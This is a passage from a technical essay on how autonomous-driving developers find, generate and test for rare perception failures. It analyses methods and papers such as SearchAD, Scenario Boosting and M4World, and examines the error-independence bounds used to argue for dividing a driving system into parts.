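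They also write that the imbalance in safety-critical perception often exceeds a million to one, while methods such as rebalancing the classes usually handle less than a thousand to one. Both figures have limitations. For the first, they cite a study that counts crashes, rather than kinds of object, to estimate how many miles of driving it would take to demonstrate safety. The second comes from a 2019 survey, which predates the large pretrained models that many developers now start from.

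Their main result concerns the gradient, the direction in which training changes the network's weights at each step. They compare an estimate that uses every example in a batch with one that counts only the rare events and sets the rest to zero. If the gradients from ordinary examples cancel out on average, both estimates are right on average, but the ordinary examples still add noise to the first:

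variance using all examples ≥ (1/p) × variance using only the rare events

Here p is the probability of a rare event. For a one-in-a-million event, the noise variance is at least a million times as large. The result also assumes that individual gradients are about as large for rare events as for ordinary ones, which Liu and Feng consider most plausible early in training.

The number of examples needed for a reliable estimate is therefore proportional to 1/p² without the filter and 1/p with it, the same rates as in Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua's noise argument. Filtering removes the noise but does not make the rare event appear any sooner. For perception, discarding the ordinary examples would also be a mistake, because much of what a network learns about unusual pedestrians comes from ordinary ones.

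### Searching recorded data

A company that collects data from its customers' cars can cover far more miles than a robotaxi fleet. Mobileye's *Diagnosing the long tail* (2026) reports daily uploads from more than 8 million vehicles, which would drive a billion miles in about four days at 30 miles a day each. But Embacher, Uhrig and colleagues at Mercedes-Benz and Esslingen University point out in *SearchAD* (2026) that collecting everything a fleet's cameras record is infeasible without a filter, so picking out the useful scenes is harder than accumulating miles.

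A common way to search works as follows:

1. A pretrained network such as CLIP turns each recorded image into an embedding, a list of numbers similar to the one it gives a fitting caption. The developer can compute the images' lists once and store them.
2. The developer types a query, such as "a person walking with crutches", and the network turns it into a list of the same kind.
3. Software ranks the images by how closely their lists match the query's.
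4. People check the top results and label the correct ones, and the developer retrains the perception system with them.

*SearchAD* is a benchmark for this ranking. Measuring what a search misses requires knowing every relevant image, so annotators examined all 423,798 images from 11 driving datasets and marked 90 rare classes, including wheelchairs, open car doors and people with crutches. This took more than a minute per image, over 7,000 hours in total. Some earlier collections used algorithms to preselect unusual scenes, which risks leaving out cases those algorithms overlook.

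The main score is average precision. At each relevant image in the ranking, it takes the share of results up to that point that are relevant, then averages these shares. If a class has two relevant images and the search ranks them first and tenth, the score is (1/1 + 2/10) / 2, or 60%. The table shows the mean score over all 90 classes, in per cent, for two of the networks that Embacher and colleagues tested.

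| Network | Query in words | Query with five example images |
|---|---|---|
| BLIP2 | 9.14 | 7.95 |
| BLIP2, fine-tuned on SearchAD | 12.06 | 11.13 |
| NARADIO, the best without fine-tuning | 14.27 | 8.31 |

NARADIO compares the query with 4,096 patches of a fairly large image. Several of the others condense the whole image into one list of numbers, which a small object may barely affect. Searches also returned medical vehicles when the query was medical staff, open boots when it was open bonnets, and dirty windscreens when it was fog.

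Even with these scores, a search can save a lot of work. When NARADIO returned as many images as a class had relevant ones, 17.9% of the results were correct on average. At that rate, if a class had 250 relevant images among 345,000, a person who checked the top 250 results would find about 45 of them. Checking 250 random images would probably find none. The roughly 205 relevant images that the search would miss are a bigger concern, since they may include the small, distant or oddly shaped cases that the perception system most needs.

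### What retraining on failures can break

A developer can also search for examples that the current model gets wrong. In *When Repair Accuracy Misleads*, Qi and Wang (2026) tried this with a vision-language model, a network that answers written questions about images. They generated pairs of yes-or-no questions about a photograph, one with the answer yes and the other no, and counted a pair as correct only if the model got both right.

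Qi and Wang found that only 45 of 100 apparent failures were clear model errors when one of them checked the cases by hand. Another 37 had wrong labels, which make a correct answer look like a failure, and 18 were ambiguous. They therefore had three other models answer each question without seeing its label, and kept a pair only if a majority agreed with both labels. This removed two thirds of the apparent failures.

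They then trained the model on the remaining failures, mixed equally with general examples. The table gives the percentage of pairs correct.

| Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| New failures of the original model | 10.0 | 82.8 |
| All question pairs, not selected for failure | 87.4 | 92.4 |
| Position of objects, not selected for failure | 66.7 | 96.8 |
| Negation, not selected for failure | 88.7 | 79.7 |

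The model corrected 88.9% of its failures on negation questions, which ask whether something is absent, but it became worse at negation overall because it started to get pairs wrong that it had previously got right. The new errors were concentrated in negation questions about objects that weren't in the picture, which were rare in the new training data. When Qi and Wang trained on failures without checking the labels, the score on all unselected pairs fell to 80.8%, below the original model's.

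They also trained a model on checked pairs chosen regardless of whether the original model had failed on them. Compared with this model, the one trained on failures did 8.5 points better on new failures but only 0.8 points better on unselected pairs, a difference that could be chance. The 8.5-point gain may partly reflect clues in the wording, since classifiers that never saw the images answered 73.2% of the new failure pairs correctly. Driving clips retrieved for one failure could similarly share a road or a type of background. A developer therefore needs to test on ordinary driving and on independently collected rare cases, as well as on more failures from the same search.

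### Scenario Boosting

In May 2026, Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua proposed a way to automate the whole process, which they call Scenario Boosting. It modifies boosting, an older technique that trains a series of models and gives more weight each time to the examples that earlier models got wrong. They treat ordinary boosting as an attempt to minimise the largest loss on any single example. Their own objective is

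worst-scenario loss = the largest, over all named scenarios s, of the average loss on variations of s

Suppose a detector has a loss of 6 on a bin bag mislabelled as a pedestrian, but an average loss of 0.1 on 200 similar scenes. It has a loss of 3 on a fallen motorcyclist and an average loss of 2.5 on 200 variations of that scene. Ordinary boosting would concentrate on the bin bag, while Scenario Boosting would choose the motorcyclist, because averaging over variations removes the effect of a single bad label.

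The formula resembles that of group DRO, but developers need not define the groups in advance, and the examples in a group can come from outside the training set. A software agent called Meteor proposes the scenarios and collects the variations:

1. It has a searchable index of millions of hours of driving. For each clip, a vision-language model has written a description of about 120 words and scored properties such as visibility and rarity.
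2. For each failure of the current model, Meteor proposes a cause. In one example, the model seems to need a visible head, torso and legs, so it gives too low a score to people who are partly hidden.
3. It turns the proposed cause into several queries, such as "Torso visible, no legs" and "Feet hidden by car hood", and ranks the results.
4. It runs the model on the retrieved scenes and accepts the failure as reproducible if the loss is significantly above average.
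5. It passes the scenes on for training. Where there are too few real ones, a generator called Genario creates more and varies the light, the weather and the position of obstacles.

Training then continues, and Meteor looks for the next scenario with a high loss.

The reproducibility check in step 4 can confirm that a group of scenes is difficult without showing why. If most of the partly hidden people in the results are also far away or in the dark, the model's loss on them will be above average even if missing legs have no effect. A better test would compare them with people at similar distances and in similar light whose legs are visible, but Mobileye's posts don't describe this comparison.

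Averaging also removes only errors that vary from scene to scene. If no sensor can detect a pedestrian behind a parked van, the objective would keep selecting that scenario unless developers excluded it, just as group DRO keeps selecting a badly labelled group.

Neither Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua's post nor Mobileye's companion post reports a measured improvement, either on the scenarios Meteor found or on ordinary driving. Mobileye also has a growing commercial interest in the claim, because it plans to run its own robotaxi service in a US city in 2027 (Popa, 2026, *Mobileye to launch its own US robotaxi service in 2027*).

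How much the method could achieve depends on how many scenarios there are. Earlier slides by the same two researchers, *Navigating The Path to Autonomous Mobility*, describe an optimistic case, in which fixing a few rare events removes much of the risk, and a pessimistic one, in which there are too many rare events for any single fix to make a noticeable difference. With Koopman's 100,000 equally common kinds of surprise, fixing 1,000 named scenarios would remove 1% of the surprises, unless each fix also helped with related ones. The 2026 post calls the tail "enumerable once you have the right semantic tools to point at it" and gives examples, such as an aeroplane on the road, but doesn't estimate how many scenarios there are.

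### Training on generated scenes

*M4World* reports the largest gain. Its developers first adapted their video generator to the tree-hauling truck, using training batches split evenly between the few real clips of it and clips of ordinary driving. They then generated 500 ten-second clips of such trucks in new scenes. The generator draws each truck inside a box that the developers specify, so nobody has to label its position by hand. They trained one detector on 50,000 real clips and another on the same clips plus the 500 generated ones.

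| Training data | Tree-hauling trucks found | Mean average precision on the regular test set |
|---|---|---|
| 50,000 real clips | 1.0% | 66.7% |
| 50,000 real and 500 generated clips | 69.7% | 66.8% |

The improvement on the trucks came with no measurable loss on common cases. But the test contained only 99 labelled boxes, and the second detector found 69 of them. These boxes probably show a few trucks in successive frames, and if the generator had learned from those same trucks, the test would have been too easy. The table also gives no false-alarm rate for the trucks, so we can't tell how often the second detector mistook other objects for them. *M4World* also did not train a detector with extra weight on the real truck clips, so the experiment does not show how much better generation is than reweighting.

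Gains are smaller when the detector already recognises the object. *SynthDrive* (2025) added 40,026 synthetic A-frame signs and 19,544 synthetic warning tripods to a set of real driving images, which raised average precision on the rare categories by 3.5% and average recall by 4.0%. In another experiment, on the public nuScenes dataset, adding 20% extra synthetic data raised mean average precision over all classes by 2.1%. The gain for motorcycles, which have few real examples, was 4.0%.

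*Digital Twin-Driven Real2Sim2Real* (2026) tested whether generated images can replace real recordings of a particular region. The table gives mean average precision for two detectors.

| Training data | DETR3D | PETR |
|---|---|---|
| Real, from the target region | 48.83 | 55.23 |
| Real, from elsewhere | 39.98 | 50.59 |
| Generated only | 45.50 | 49.07 |
| Generated, plus real from elsewhere | 51.02 | 55.79 |

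Generated images alone did worse than real ones from the target region, and with PETR they did slightly worse than real ones from elsewhere. Combining generated images with real ones from elsewhere worked best for both detectors. The test concerns a new region, so it is only indirect evidence about rare situations.

*The Impact of Synthetic Data on Object Detection Model Performance* (2025) similarly found that detectors trained only on synthetic images did far worse on ordinary test images than those trained on real ones, but that mixing the two helped, especially when real images were scarce. Half-realistic synthetic scenes helped on ordinary test images but hardly at all on images from a different source, while the reverse was true of random scenes. A developer might therefore choose different synthetic images to handle rare cases than to raise the average score.

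### Making dangerous events frequent in simulation

Developers can also change how often dangerous events happen in simulation. Suppose a neighbouring car cuts in sharply once in 100,000 encounters on real roads, and a simulator makes it do so once in 10. To estimate the real crash rate, the developer counts each resulting crash as 1/10,000 of a crash, the real probability of the cut-in divided by the simulated one. This technique, called importance sampling, can give the right answer on average from far fewer simulated miles.

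The weakness of correcting for differences between simulated and real probabilities is that the corrections multiply. If a dangerous encounter depends on 20 successive decisions, each either half or twice as likely in the simulator as in reality, the combined correction can range from about one millionth to one million, so a few runs can dominate the estimate.

In 2023, Feng and colleagues introduced dense deep reinforcement learning to deal with this problem. They used only safety-critical moments to train simulated drivers to perform dangerous manoeuvres around the car under test. Liu and Feng report that this greatly reduced training noise. Their variance formula suits this case well, because a simulated driver learns almost nothing about creating danger from moments when nobody is near the car.

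*Accurately Predicting Probabilities of Safety-Critical Rare Events for Intelligent Systems* (Bai, Yang and colleagues, 2024) extended the idea to predicting danger by making dangerous events a larger share of the dataset in stages. Suppose one moment in a million is dangerous, and each of three stages discards 99% of the safe moments. About half of the remaining moments are then dangerous. But if each stage also mistakenly discards 10% of the dangerous moments, 27% of them are lost by the end, and the most unusual ones are probably the easiest to lose.

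These methods deal mainly with how cars behave, but testing perception also requires realistic sensor data. In February 2026, Waymo announced a simulator that creates camera and lidar data for scenes its cars have never recorded, such as ones with an elephant or a tornado. It builds on Google DeepMind's Genie 3, which was trained on a large and varied collection of videos. The Decoder's *Waymo taps Google Deepmind's Genie 3 to simulate driving scenarios* (2026) notes that Waymo presents the simulator as preparation for rare situations but published no benchmark results or independent evaluation.

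### Failures that nobody can name

A text search can find only problems that can be described in words. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua define a reproducible error as "simply a scenario the VLRM agent can name", where the agent is Meteor. This definition excludes failures that recur for a reason the agent cannot describe, such as a faint pattern that one camera produces whenever the sun is low. Mobileye also deliberately excludes "black swans", its term for combinations of rare conditions that will essentially never recur.

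Developers can find some failures before anyone has named them. Tesla has proposed "shadow mode", in which software compares what it would have done with what the human driver did and flags the differences. According to Liu and Feng, the research literature gives no details of how it works. It would miss any case where the driver and the software make the same mistake.

An automated search can also find failures outside its initial list of suspected ones. *VisionPsy-Nano* (2026) describes a loop that tests a vision-language model mostly on the kinds of data where the model has failed often, but sometimes on other kinds. After each round, a second model groups the new failures and rewrites the list. The loop eventually replaced everything on the initial list and found failures in categories the list had not covered, including garbled arithmetic, though it could find failures only in the data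 it had.

A developer who has one recorded example of a failure but no name for it can use the image as the search query. In *SearchAD*, the best score for image queries without fine-tuning was 8.31%, compared with 14.27% for text queries. The search can also match the wrong feature, such as returning more pictures of the same street when glare caused the failure.

Generated scenes may also leave out the detail that causes the error. Suppose a detector misses road workers because wet reflective strips dazzle the camera. If a developer asks for "road workers in yellow jackets", the generator may draw dry jackets, and the detector can learn to recognise every generated worker while still missing real ones in the rain. *Latent World Models for Automated Driving* (2026), a survey, warns that generators guided towards dangerous scenes can also produce implausible ones, so better results on those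 scenes may not reduce real risk.

*M4World* used a vision-language model to check whether its generated objects matched their written descriptions. The model judged that 59.1% did, compared with 75.4% of objects in real footage. The score for real footage shows that the judge or the descriptions were often wrong, but the gap suggests that generation also loses details, and nobody knows in advance whether a lost detail is the one that caused the failure.

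The best way to check whether generated examples help is to test the detector on real examples that neither it nor the generator has trained on. This is hardest for the rarest cases, where generation would be most useful. With at most four clips of tree-hauling trucks, setting two aside would leave at most two for the generator to learn from, and we couldn't tell from a test on two trucks whether a detector finds 70% of them or 95%.

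## How much does dividing the task into parts help?

Decomposition means dividing a task into parts, each with a defined output. Parts that do the same job in different ways can compensate for each other's errors. Engineers can also test each part on far more examples than they could collect of the whole car failing. Developers can divide the task by situation too, for instance by training a specialist network for construction sites.

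### How many miles would show that a car is safe?

If a system fails in a share ε of trials, the chance that it gets through n trials without failing is (1 − ε)^n, or about e^(−εn). This falls to 5% when εn reaches 3. A tester who has seen n trials and no failures can therefore say with 95% confidence that

failure rate ≤ 3/n

By the rule of three, showing that a system fails less than once in a million trials takes about three million trials without a failure. With far fewer than 1/ε trials, a tester would probably see no failures whether the true failure rate was ε or 2ε, so they couldn't tell the two rates apart.

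Kalra and Paddock (2016) applied this to driverless cars in *Driving to Safety*, a report for the research organisation RAND. The table gives the miles needed for 95% confidence, using 2013 US rates for human drivers.

| What the test should show | Deaths (1.09 per 100 million miles) | Reported injuries (77) | Reported crashes (190) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rate no higher than for people, if none occur in the test | 275 million | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
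| The rate itself, to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| Rate 20% lower than for people, with an 80% chance of detecting it | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need 12.5 years to cover 275 million miles and about 500 years to cover 11 billion. If the cars were only 5% safer than human drivers, it would take 215 billion miles to show that they were safer.

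Waymo's 271 million driverless miles are close to the lowest estimate of the distance needed to assess deaths, but that estimate assumes that nobody dies during the test. The company already has enough data for less rare outcomes. Over about 221 million miles to March 2026, Waymo reports about 3 crashes with serious injuries, 94% fewer than the 50 or so that human drivers would have had. In Atlanta, Waymo (2026) reports a statistically significant 86% reduction in injury crashes after only 5.4 million miles. But human drivers would have had only about 1.2 crashes with serious or fatal injuries over that distance, so the Atlanta data alone can't show whether the cars prevent the worst crashes.

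Mileage is also weak evidence about conditions in which the cars have not driven. Analysts cited by Quartz (2026) point out that Waymo's cars travel only on urban roads that the company has already mapped. Strictly, the miles are evidence only about the software version that drove them, because any update could introduce new errors.

### When error rates multiply

Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua (2016), in *On the Sample Complexity of End-to-end Training vs. Semantic Abstraction Training*, argue that dividing a task into parts can avoid the 1/ε limit. Suppose a car hits the vehicle ahead only if its camera system and its radar system both miss it. If each system misses one vehicle in a million, and the misses are independent, both miss the same vehicle once in a trillion. Confirming each system's rate separately takes a few million examples, while confirming the combined rate directly would take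 about three trillion.

Errors are seldom fully independent, so the paper allows for limited dependence. It calls an error c-approximately independent of the errors before it if

P(error, given the earlier errors) ≤ c × P(error)

If c is 1, the earlier errors don't make this one any more likely. Now suppose that a failure requires T errors at once. Its probability is the probability of error 1, times the probability of error 2 given error 1, and so on. Putting the limit in place of each factor gives

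P(failure) ≤ c^T × P(error 1) × P(error 2) × … × P(error T)

In the paper's example, three errors each have a probability of about 10^(−6) and c is 1.1, so the bound is 1.1³ × 10^(−18), or about 1.3 × 10^(−18).

Testers can use this formula with measured limits on the probability of each error. If m tests show no error of one kind, a standard inequality limits its probability to 4 × ln(T/δ)/m, where T is the number of kinds of error and δ is the accepted chance that any of the T limits is wrong. With three kinds of error, ten million tests and a δ of 5%, each limit is about 1.6 × 10^(−6), and the bound on the probability of failure is about 6 × 10^(−18). If testers ignored the parts and saw no failures of the whole system in the same ten million tests, the rule of three would give a much weaker limit of 3 × 10^(−7).

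The error rates of separate parts multiply together only when the parts back each other up. Many parts of a driving system instead form a chain, in which one part finds the objects, another predicts where they will go, and another plans a path. A mistake in any of them can cause a crash, so their error rates add. Five parts that each fail once in a million trials could together fail once in 200,000. Dividing a task into a chain may make the system easier to train and debug, but it doesn't reduce errors by the enormous factors in the formula.

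### How independent are the errors?

The bound depends heavily on c. With c at 1,000 instead of 1.1, the formula gives 10^9 × 10^(−18), or 10^(−9), which is about 750 million times higher. A c of 1,000 may not sound alarming, because a part that normally fails once in a million trials would still work 99.9% of the time when the others have failed. The formula is pessimistic here because it applies c to the first error too, which has no earlier errors to depend on. Without that extra factor, the bound is 10^(−12).

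A long tail can easily produce this much dependence. Suppose one scene in 1,000 is difficult, and two detectors each fail in 10% of the difficult scenes and almost never in other scenes. Even if their errors are independent within the difficult scenes, both fail in 1% of those, which is one scene in 100,000 overall. Multiplying their average error rates, each one in 10,000, would give an estimate of one scene in 100 million. The true rate is 1,000 times that estimate, so c is 1,000. In this example, c is one divided by the share of difficult scenes, so it grows as those scenes become rarer.

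Testing the parts separately doesn't measure c. To confirm that a radar system misses at most 1.1 in a million of the vehicles that the camera missed, a tester needs about 2.7 million such vehicles. If the camera misses one in a million, finding that many takes about 2.7 trillion vehicles, as many as testing the two systems together. The theorem therefore replaces most of the testing with an assumption about how the errors are related. Developers can partly check this assumption by searching recordings for scenes where one part failed and running the other parts on them, though the failures they find may not be typical.

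Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua also multiply the probability that a vehicle is directly ahead by the probability that the detector misses it, although only the miss is an error. A crash can happen if both occur. They assume that the detector is no more likely to miss a vehicle in a dangerous position than one anywhere else, which lets developers measure the miss rate on every vehicle in the image, including the many that pose no danger. They assume this because vehicles directly ahead are close and so easier to detect, and because rare types of vehicle are more likely to be at the side of the road.

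The assumption is plausible for tractors but may not hold for the fallen motorcycle rider, an example from Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua's 2026 post. Suppose one object in 1,000 is in the car's path and one in 10 million is a fallen rider, and every fallen rider is in the path. The detector misses half of the fallen riders and one in a million of all other objects. Its miss rate over all objects is 1.05 in a million, so the riders hardly affect it. Among objects in the path, however, one in 10,000 is a fallen rider, and the miss rate is 51 in a million. That makes c about 49, far above the paper's assumed maximum of 1. Lost cargo and loose tyres could have the same effect, since they are also mostly found in the road.

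Software engineers had already seen shared failures in conventional programs. For *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming* (1986), John Knight and Nancy Leveson gave the same specification to 27 students, who each wrote a program without consulting the others. Most of the programs were very reliable, but at least two failed together in 1,255 of a million tests, far more often than they would have if their errors had been independent. Some inputs were harder than others, and different students made mistakes on them.

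Separately trained neural networks can share errors too. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compares more than 350 language models. On one set of questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. The larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when they came from different companies. These models answer written questions, so the 60% figure can't be applied to cameras and lidar.

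Different kinds of sensor probably share fewer errors than two networks that process the same image. Darkness hampers a camera but not lidar or radar, though heavy rain or spray can affect both a camera and lidar. Training can also cause networks for different sensors to make the same errors. In slides for investors, Shashua and Shalev-Schwartz describe a system that labels recordings automatically, partly with an expensive lidar. If the camera, radar and lidar networks all learn from labels made this way, and the labels omit people lying in the road, all three networks could learn to miss such people.

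The same slides propose a majority vote among three sensor systems. If each system fails with probability ε and the failures are independent, the chance that at least two fail together is about 3ε². Treating each hour as one trial, if each system fails once in 1,000 hours, the vote fails about three times in a million hours. If a tenth of each system's failures instead have a cause that makes all three fail together, the vote fails about 102 times in a million hours. That is about 10 times less often than a single system, compared with more than 300 times less often if all failures are independent.

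A vote needs a yes-or-no question, such as whether to brake hard. For deciding where a lane runs, the slides propose three systems: a primary that predicts the lane, a guardian that checks the prediction, and a fallback that supplies its own prediction if the guardian rejects the first. The car follows a wrong lane only if two of them fail: the primary errs and the guardian accepts, the guardian rejects a correct prediction and the fallback errs, or the primary and the fallback both err. If the failures are independent, the total probability is again at most about 3ε². But a guardian trained on the same recordings as the primary may accept the primary's wrong predictions.

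### Failures when every part works

The 2016 paper goes on to bound the failure rate of the whole system. Each part in this calculation protects against one type of accident, such as hitting a pedestrian. The bound amounts to

P(system fails) ≤ P(part 1 fails) + … + P(part k fails) + P(system fails although every part works)

The published version doubles the probabilities for the parts, which makes little difference. Multiplication can make each of those terms tiny, but it does not reduce the last one, which Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua say covers events beyond the developers' control, such as a burst tyre. They assume that this term is close to zero.

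Dividing the task into parts can also leave dangers that no part is assigned to handle. In Koopman's example of a construction worker holding a portable stop sign, one detector can correctly identify the person and another the stop sign. If no part is designed to recognize that the worker is controlling the sign, the car may drive on too early even though every part met its specification.

If all the parts together contributed 10^(−18) and the last term were 10^(−7), the system would fail about once in ten million trials. Testers would again need about 30 million trials to confirm that rate, because they cannot divide a failure among parts without knowing its cause. Situations that developers did not foresee are common in a long tail, so there is little reason to assume that the last term is negligible.

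### Compound or end-to-end?

Mobileye calls its design compound AI. According to the company's *Compound AI* (2025), the design combines specialised models for sensing, planning and acting with several kinds of sensor as backup and some safety rules that engineers write rather than leave to training. An end-to-end system, by contrast, uses one network for the whole task.

*Autonomous decisions* (Shashua and Shalev-Shwartz, 2024) describes the choice between compound and end-to-end systems as a trade-off between bias and variance. Bias is error caused by a design that can't represent something that matters. For example, a list of objects with positions and speeds might not show that a pedestrian is waving the car through. Variance is error caused by training data that are too limited to determine the right answer. Dividing the task into parts, as a compound system does, adds some bias but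 reduces variance. An end-to-end system has more variance and relies on huge amounts of data to reduce it.

Shashua and Shalev-Shwartz use the example of an agricultural vehicle at the side of the road to show how dividing the task can reduce the data needed. A vehicle detector learns from every such vehicle in view. A network trained only to imitate driving learns little from the vehicle unless the driver reacts to it, so it may need recordings in which the vehicle is directly ahead. But they acknowledge that an end-to-end network can have a second output that lists the surrounding objects, and can learn from labelled vehicles in the same way. Much of the saving therefore comes from the extra labels and doesn't require separate networks.

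Their post also estimates how long it takes to remove rare failures by collecting them. It assumes a million cars that each drive an hour a day, and 1,000 rare situations that each cause a failure once in a billion hours. Together the situations cause one failure per million hours, or about one a day across the fleet. Mobileye's target is one failure in 10 million hours, so engineers must fix about 900 of the situations, which the post estimates would take around three years. It would actually take a little over six, because new situations turn up less often as fewer remain. With 100 left, the next takes about ten days to appear, and the total is about 1,000 × ln 10, or 2,300 days. A compound system with the same 1,000 failures would need just as long, so the delay is a reason not to rely on collection alone, whichever design a developer uses.

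The investor slides also include an argument about combining sensors. It uses an artificial problem with two easy clues and one difficult clue, each wrong with probability ε. Networks trained separately on each clue reach an error on the order of ε² when they vote. A single network trained on all three clues quickly learns the two easy ones, then stays at an error of ε for a long time, because it can improve only on the examples where the easy clues disagree, a fraction of about 2ε. According to the slides, it needs about 1/ε times as long as it would take to learn the difficult clue alone, which is a thousand times as long if ε is one in 1,000. Nobody has shown that cameras and lidar behave like these clues, and a developer could also train the camera network first and join it to the others afterwards.

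Imitation has another weakness that more data does not fix. Most drivers slow down at a stop sign without stopping completely, so a network that predicts what a person would do learns the common mistake instead of the rarer correct behaviour. According to the 2024 post, Elon Musk has said that Tesla had to remove these rolling stops from its training data. So engineers who train an end-to-end system still write rules, but they apply them to the data, where Shashua and Shalev-Shwartz think mistakes are harder to find.

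General Motors also uses the term compound AI, for a design closer to end-to-end. In *Compound AI*, Agarwal (2026), who directs the company's onboard autonomy work, describes one shared network that processes the sensor data and feeds two parts, one that lists objects and one that plans the car's path. Hand-written physical limits and safety margins then constrain the path. He considers purely modular systems easier to test but worse at generalising to rare situations. He gives no measurements, and describes the design as a way to handle 99% of everyday driving, with the long tail left to other research.

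GM's shared network shows why dividing the task into parts may not make the errors independent. If the network fails to register a fallen rider, the object list can omit the rider and the planned path can fail to account for them. A safety limit that relies on the object list then won't respond to the rider. The parts have separate outputs, but c could be almost as large as if there were only one part.

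*The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (2026) argues for end-to-end driving, in which a single network handles the whole task, because the possible situations are effectively unlimited and engineers can spend years writing rules for rare ones. The network can learn intermediate descriptions that suit the whole task instead of using ones that engineers chose. The paper reports that networks trained on millions of hours of driving from large fleets respond appropriately to construction zones, emergency vehicles and unusual pedestrians, although nobody programmed those responses. Agarwal agrees that such systems generalise well, and adds that they can learn from recorded driving without labels.

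Zheng and colleagues' experiment partly supports this, since their networks apparently combined highway driving with passing an obstacle. Hand-written limits can also be wrong in rare situations. A common score for driving software heavily penalises leaving the road, but *WOD-E2E* points out that in some emergencies a car might reasonably move partly off the road to avoid a crash. A limit that always kept the car on the road could prevent the right response. However, we can't tell from a network's appropriate response in some construction zones how often it fails in others, and we need to know that to make a claim about its reliability.

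Shashua and Shalev-Shwartz regard Waymo as clear evidence that an engineered system's bias can be small enough for safe driving. Waymo's crash figures support this where it operates, but they don't show how much of its safety comes from dividing the task, because Waymo also uses lidar and detailed maps and limits which roads it drives on. The 2024 and 2025 posts give no measured failure rate for Mobileye. Shashua said in July 2026 that there was "no open scientific problem in the software stacks that we are developing", according to Bloomberg's *Mobileye Founder Stepping Down as CEO After Volatile Run* (2026), but he was assessing his own company's product as its chief executive.

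None of these companies' posts contains a fair comparison, which would give both designs the same sensors, recordings and computing power and measure their errors in the same rare situations. The designs are also becoming more alike. Mobileye's slides include a branch that goes straight from sensor data to driving commands, as a less reliable backup, and end-to-end networks can list objects. The whole car's failure rate probably depends less on what a developer calls the design than on which data, labels and layers its parts share.

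### Separate parts for frequent and rare classes

A developer can also divide the task by how common the cases are, so that frequent classes no longer dominate the training of the part that handles rare ones. Chu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tried this on image classification in *OSDTW*. They ranked the classes by number of training images and split the list into a frequent half and a rare half. Both halves share the network's early layers, but each has its own final part, called a decoder, to score its classes.

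Sharing more layers lets the rare classes use features learned from many more images, which reduces variance. It also forces both halves to use the same features when different ones might suit them better, which adds bias. Chu and colleagues derived an approximate formula for the expected error:

error ≈ variance of the shared layers + bias from sharing + variance of the decoders

They use it to choose the design before the main training:

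1. They train a separate network for each half and measure how much the two networks differ, and how sensitive each one's predictions are to its weights.
2. They put these measurements into the formula to choose how many layers to share and how much weight to give each half. They then train one network on both halves with those weights.
3. They keep the chosen number of its early layers, attach the decoders from step 1 and briefly retrain the decoders.

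For a new image, the system puts the two decoders' scores in a single list and picks the class with the highest score, so it needs no separate router to choose between the decoders. The table shows accuracy on ImageNet-LT, in per cent, for methods that use the same type of network.

| Method | All classes | Rare | Medium | Frequent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OSDTW | 62.0 | 34.9 | 58.3 | 76.3 |
| LiVT | 60.9 | 32.1 | 56.2 | 75.8 |
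| PaCo | 60.3 | 43.5 | 57.0 | 70.4 |
| DeiT-LT | 59.1 | 40.0 | 58.3 | 66.6 |

OSDTW has the best overall accuracy and improves on LiVT in all three groups of classes. But PaCo, which doesn't split the classes, scores 8.6 points higher than OSDTW on rare classes and 5.9 points lower on frequent ones, so a developer who cared most about rare classes would choose PaCo.

Further tests suggest that the division itself contributed little. With all 12 early layers shared, the network reached the same 62.0% on ImageNet-LT when the frequent half had a weight of 0.6. On a long-tailed version of CIFAR-100, choosing the best number of shared layers gained about 0.2%, while choosing the best weights gained about 0.8%. In the ImageNet-LT test, accuracy on rare classes kept rising as the frequent half received more weight. Chu and colleagues attribute this to the small number of rare images, which makes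 training on them noisy. In their design, the rare classes apparently gained more from good shared features than from more weight on the rare half.

Chu and colleagues list older results for a different network, which also show no clear advantage from using experts (networks that specialise in different parts of the data). RIDE, a 2021 method with four experts, scored 56.8% overall and 35.9% on rare classes, while PaCo scored 58.2% and 37.2% with the same type of network.

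### What a router can gain and lose

A specialist can help only when the system uses it. The router, the part that decides which situation the system is in, therefore limits how much the specialist can help.

In a hypothetical set of a million cases, 1,000 (0.1%) show a rare situation. The general model gets 40% of these wrong, and a specialist model would get only 2% wrong. The router recognises 90% of the rare cases, so the specialist handles 900 of them and makes 18 errors. The general model handles the other 100 and makes 40 errors. This reduces the error rate in the rare situation from 40% to 5.8%. A perfect specialist would reduce it only to 4%, so once the specialist is good, further improvement has to come mainly from the router.

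The router can also send common cases to the specialist by mistake. Suppose it does this with 0.1% of common cases, and the specialist, which was trained on few ordinary scenes, gets 30% of those wrong. For simplicity, assume the general model would have handled all the misrouted cases correctly.

| Arrangement | Errors on 1,000 rare cases | Added errors on 999,000 common cases | Errors saved overall |
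|---|---|---|---|
| General model only | 400 | 0 | 0 |
| Router that misdirects no common cases | 58 | 0 | 342 |
| The same, with a perfect specialist | 40 | 0 | 360 |
| Router that misdirects 0.1% of common cases | 58 | 300 | 42 |

A router that correctly sends 99.9% of common cases to the general model still loses nearly nine tenths of the overall gain from dividing the task. Common cases are so numerous that they make up more than half of what the specialist receives. If the router misdirected just over 0.11% of them, the combined system would make as many errors as the general model alone.

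If each error in the rare situation did ten times as much harm as one in an ordinary scene, the 342 errors avoided would easily outweigh the 300 added. Developers can also train the specialist on some ordinary scenes. If it then got only 3% of the misdirected cases wrong, it would add 30 errors instead of 300. If the specialist only slows the car down, a misdirected case delays the trip and perhaps annoys the driver behind.

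The calculation also assumes that the rare cases the router misses are no harder than the rest. But the router and the general model use the same sensor data, so a rider half hidden by spray may cause errors in both. If the general model errs on 80% of the rare cases that the router misses, instead of 40%, the error rate in the rare situation rises to 9.8%. The same dependence between errors weakens the 2016 theorem.

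A router must be more accurate when the situation is rarer. If the situation occurs once in a million cases and the other figures are unchanged, the router can misdirect only about one common case in 900,000 before the specialist does more harm than good. The router must also be more accurate when there are more specialists. Suppose a developer built 1,000 specialists, each with its own detector, and each detector wrongly accepted 0.1% of common cases, independently of the others. About 63% of all common cases would then go to at least one specialist. To keep the total near 0.1%, each detector could wrongly accept only one common case in a million. Each would also have to recognise a situation for which the developer might have only a few recordings.

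## Can a system tell that it is in an unusual situation?

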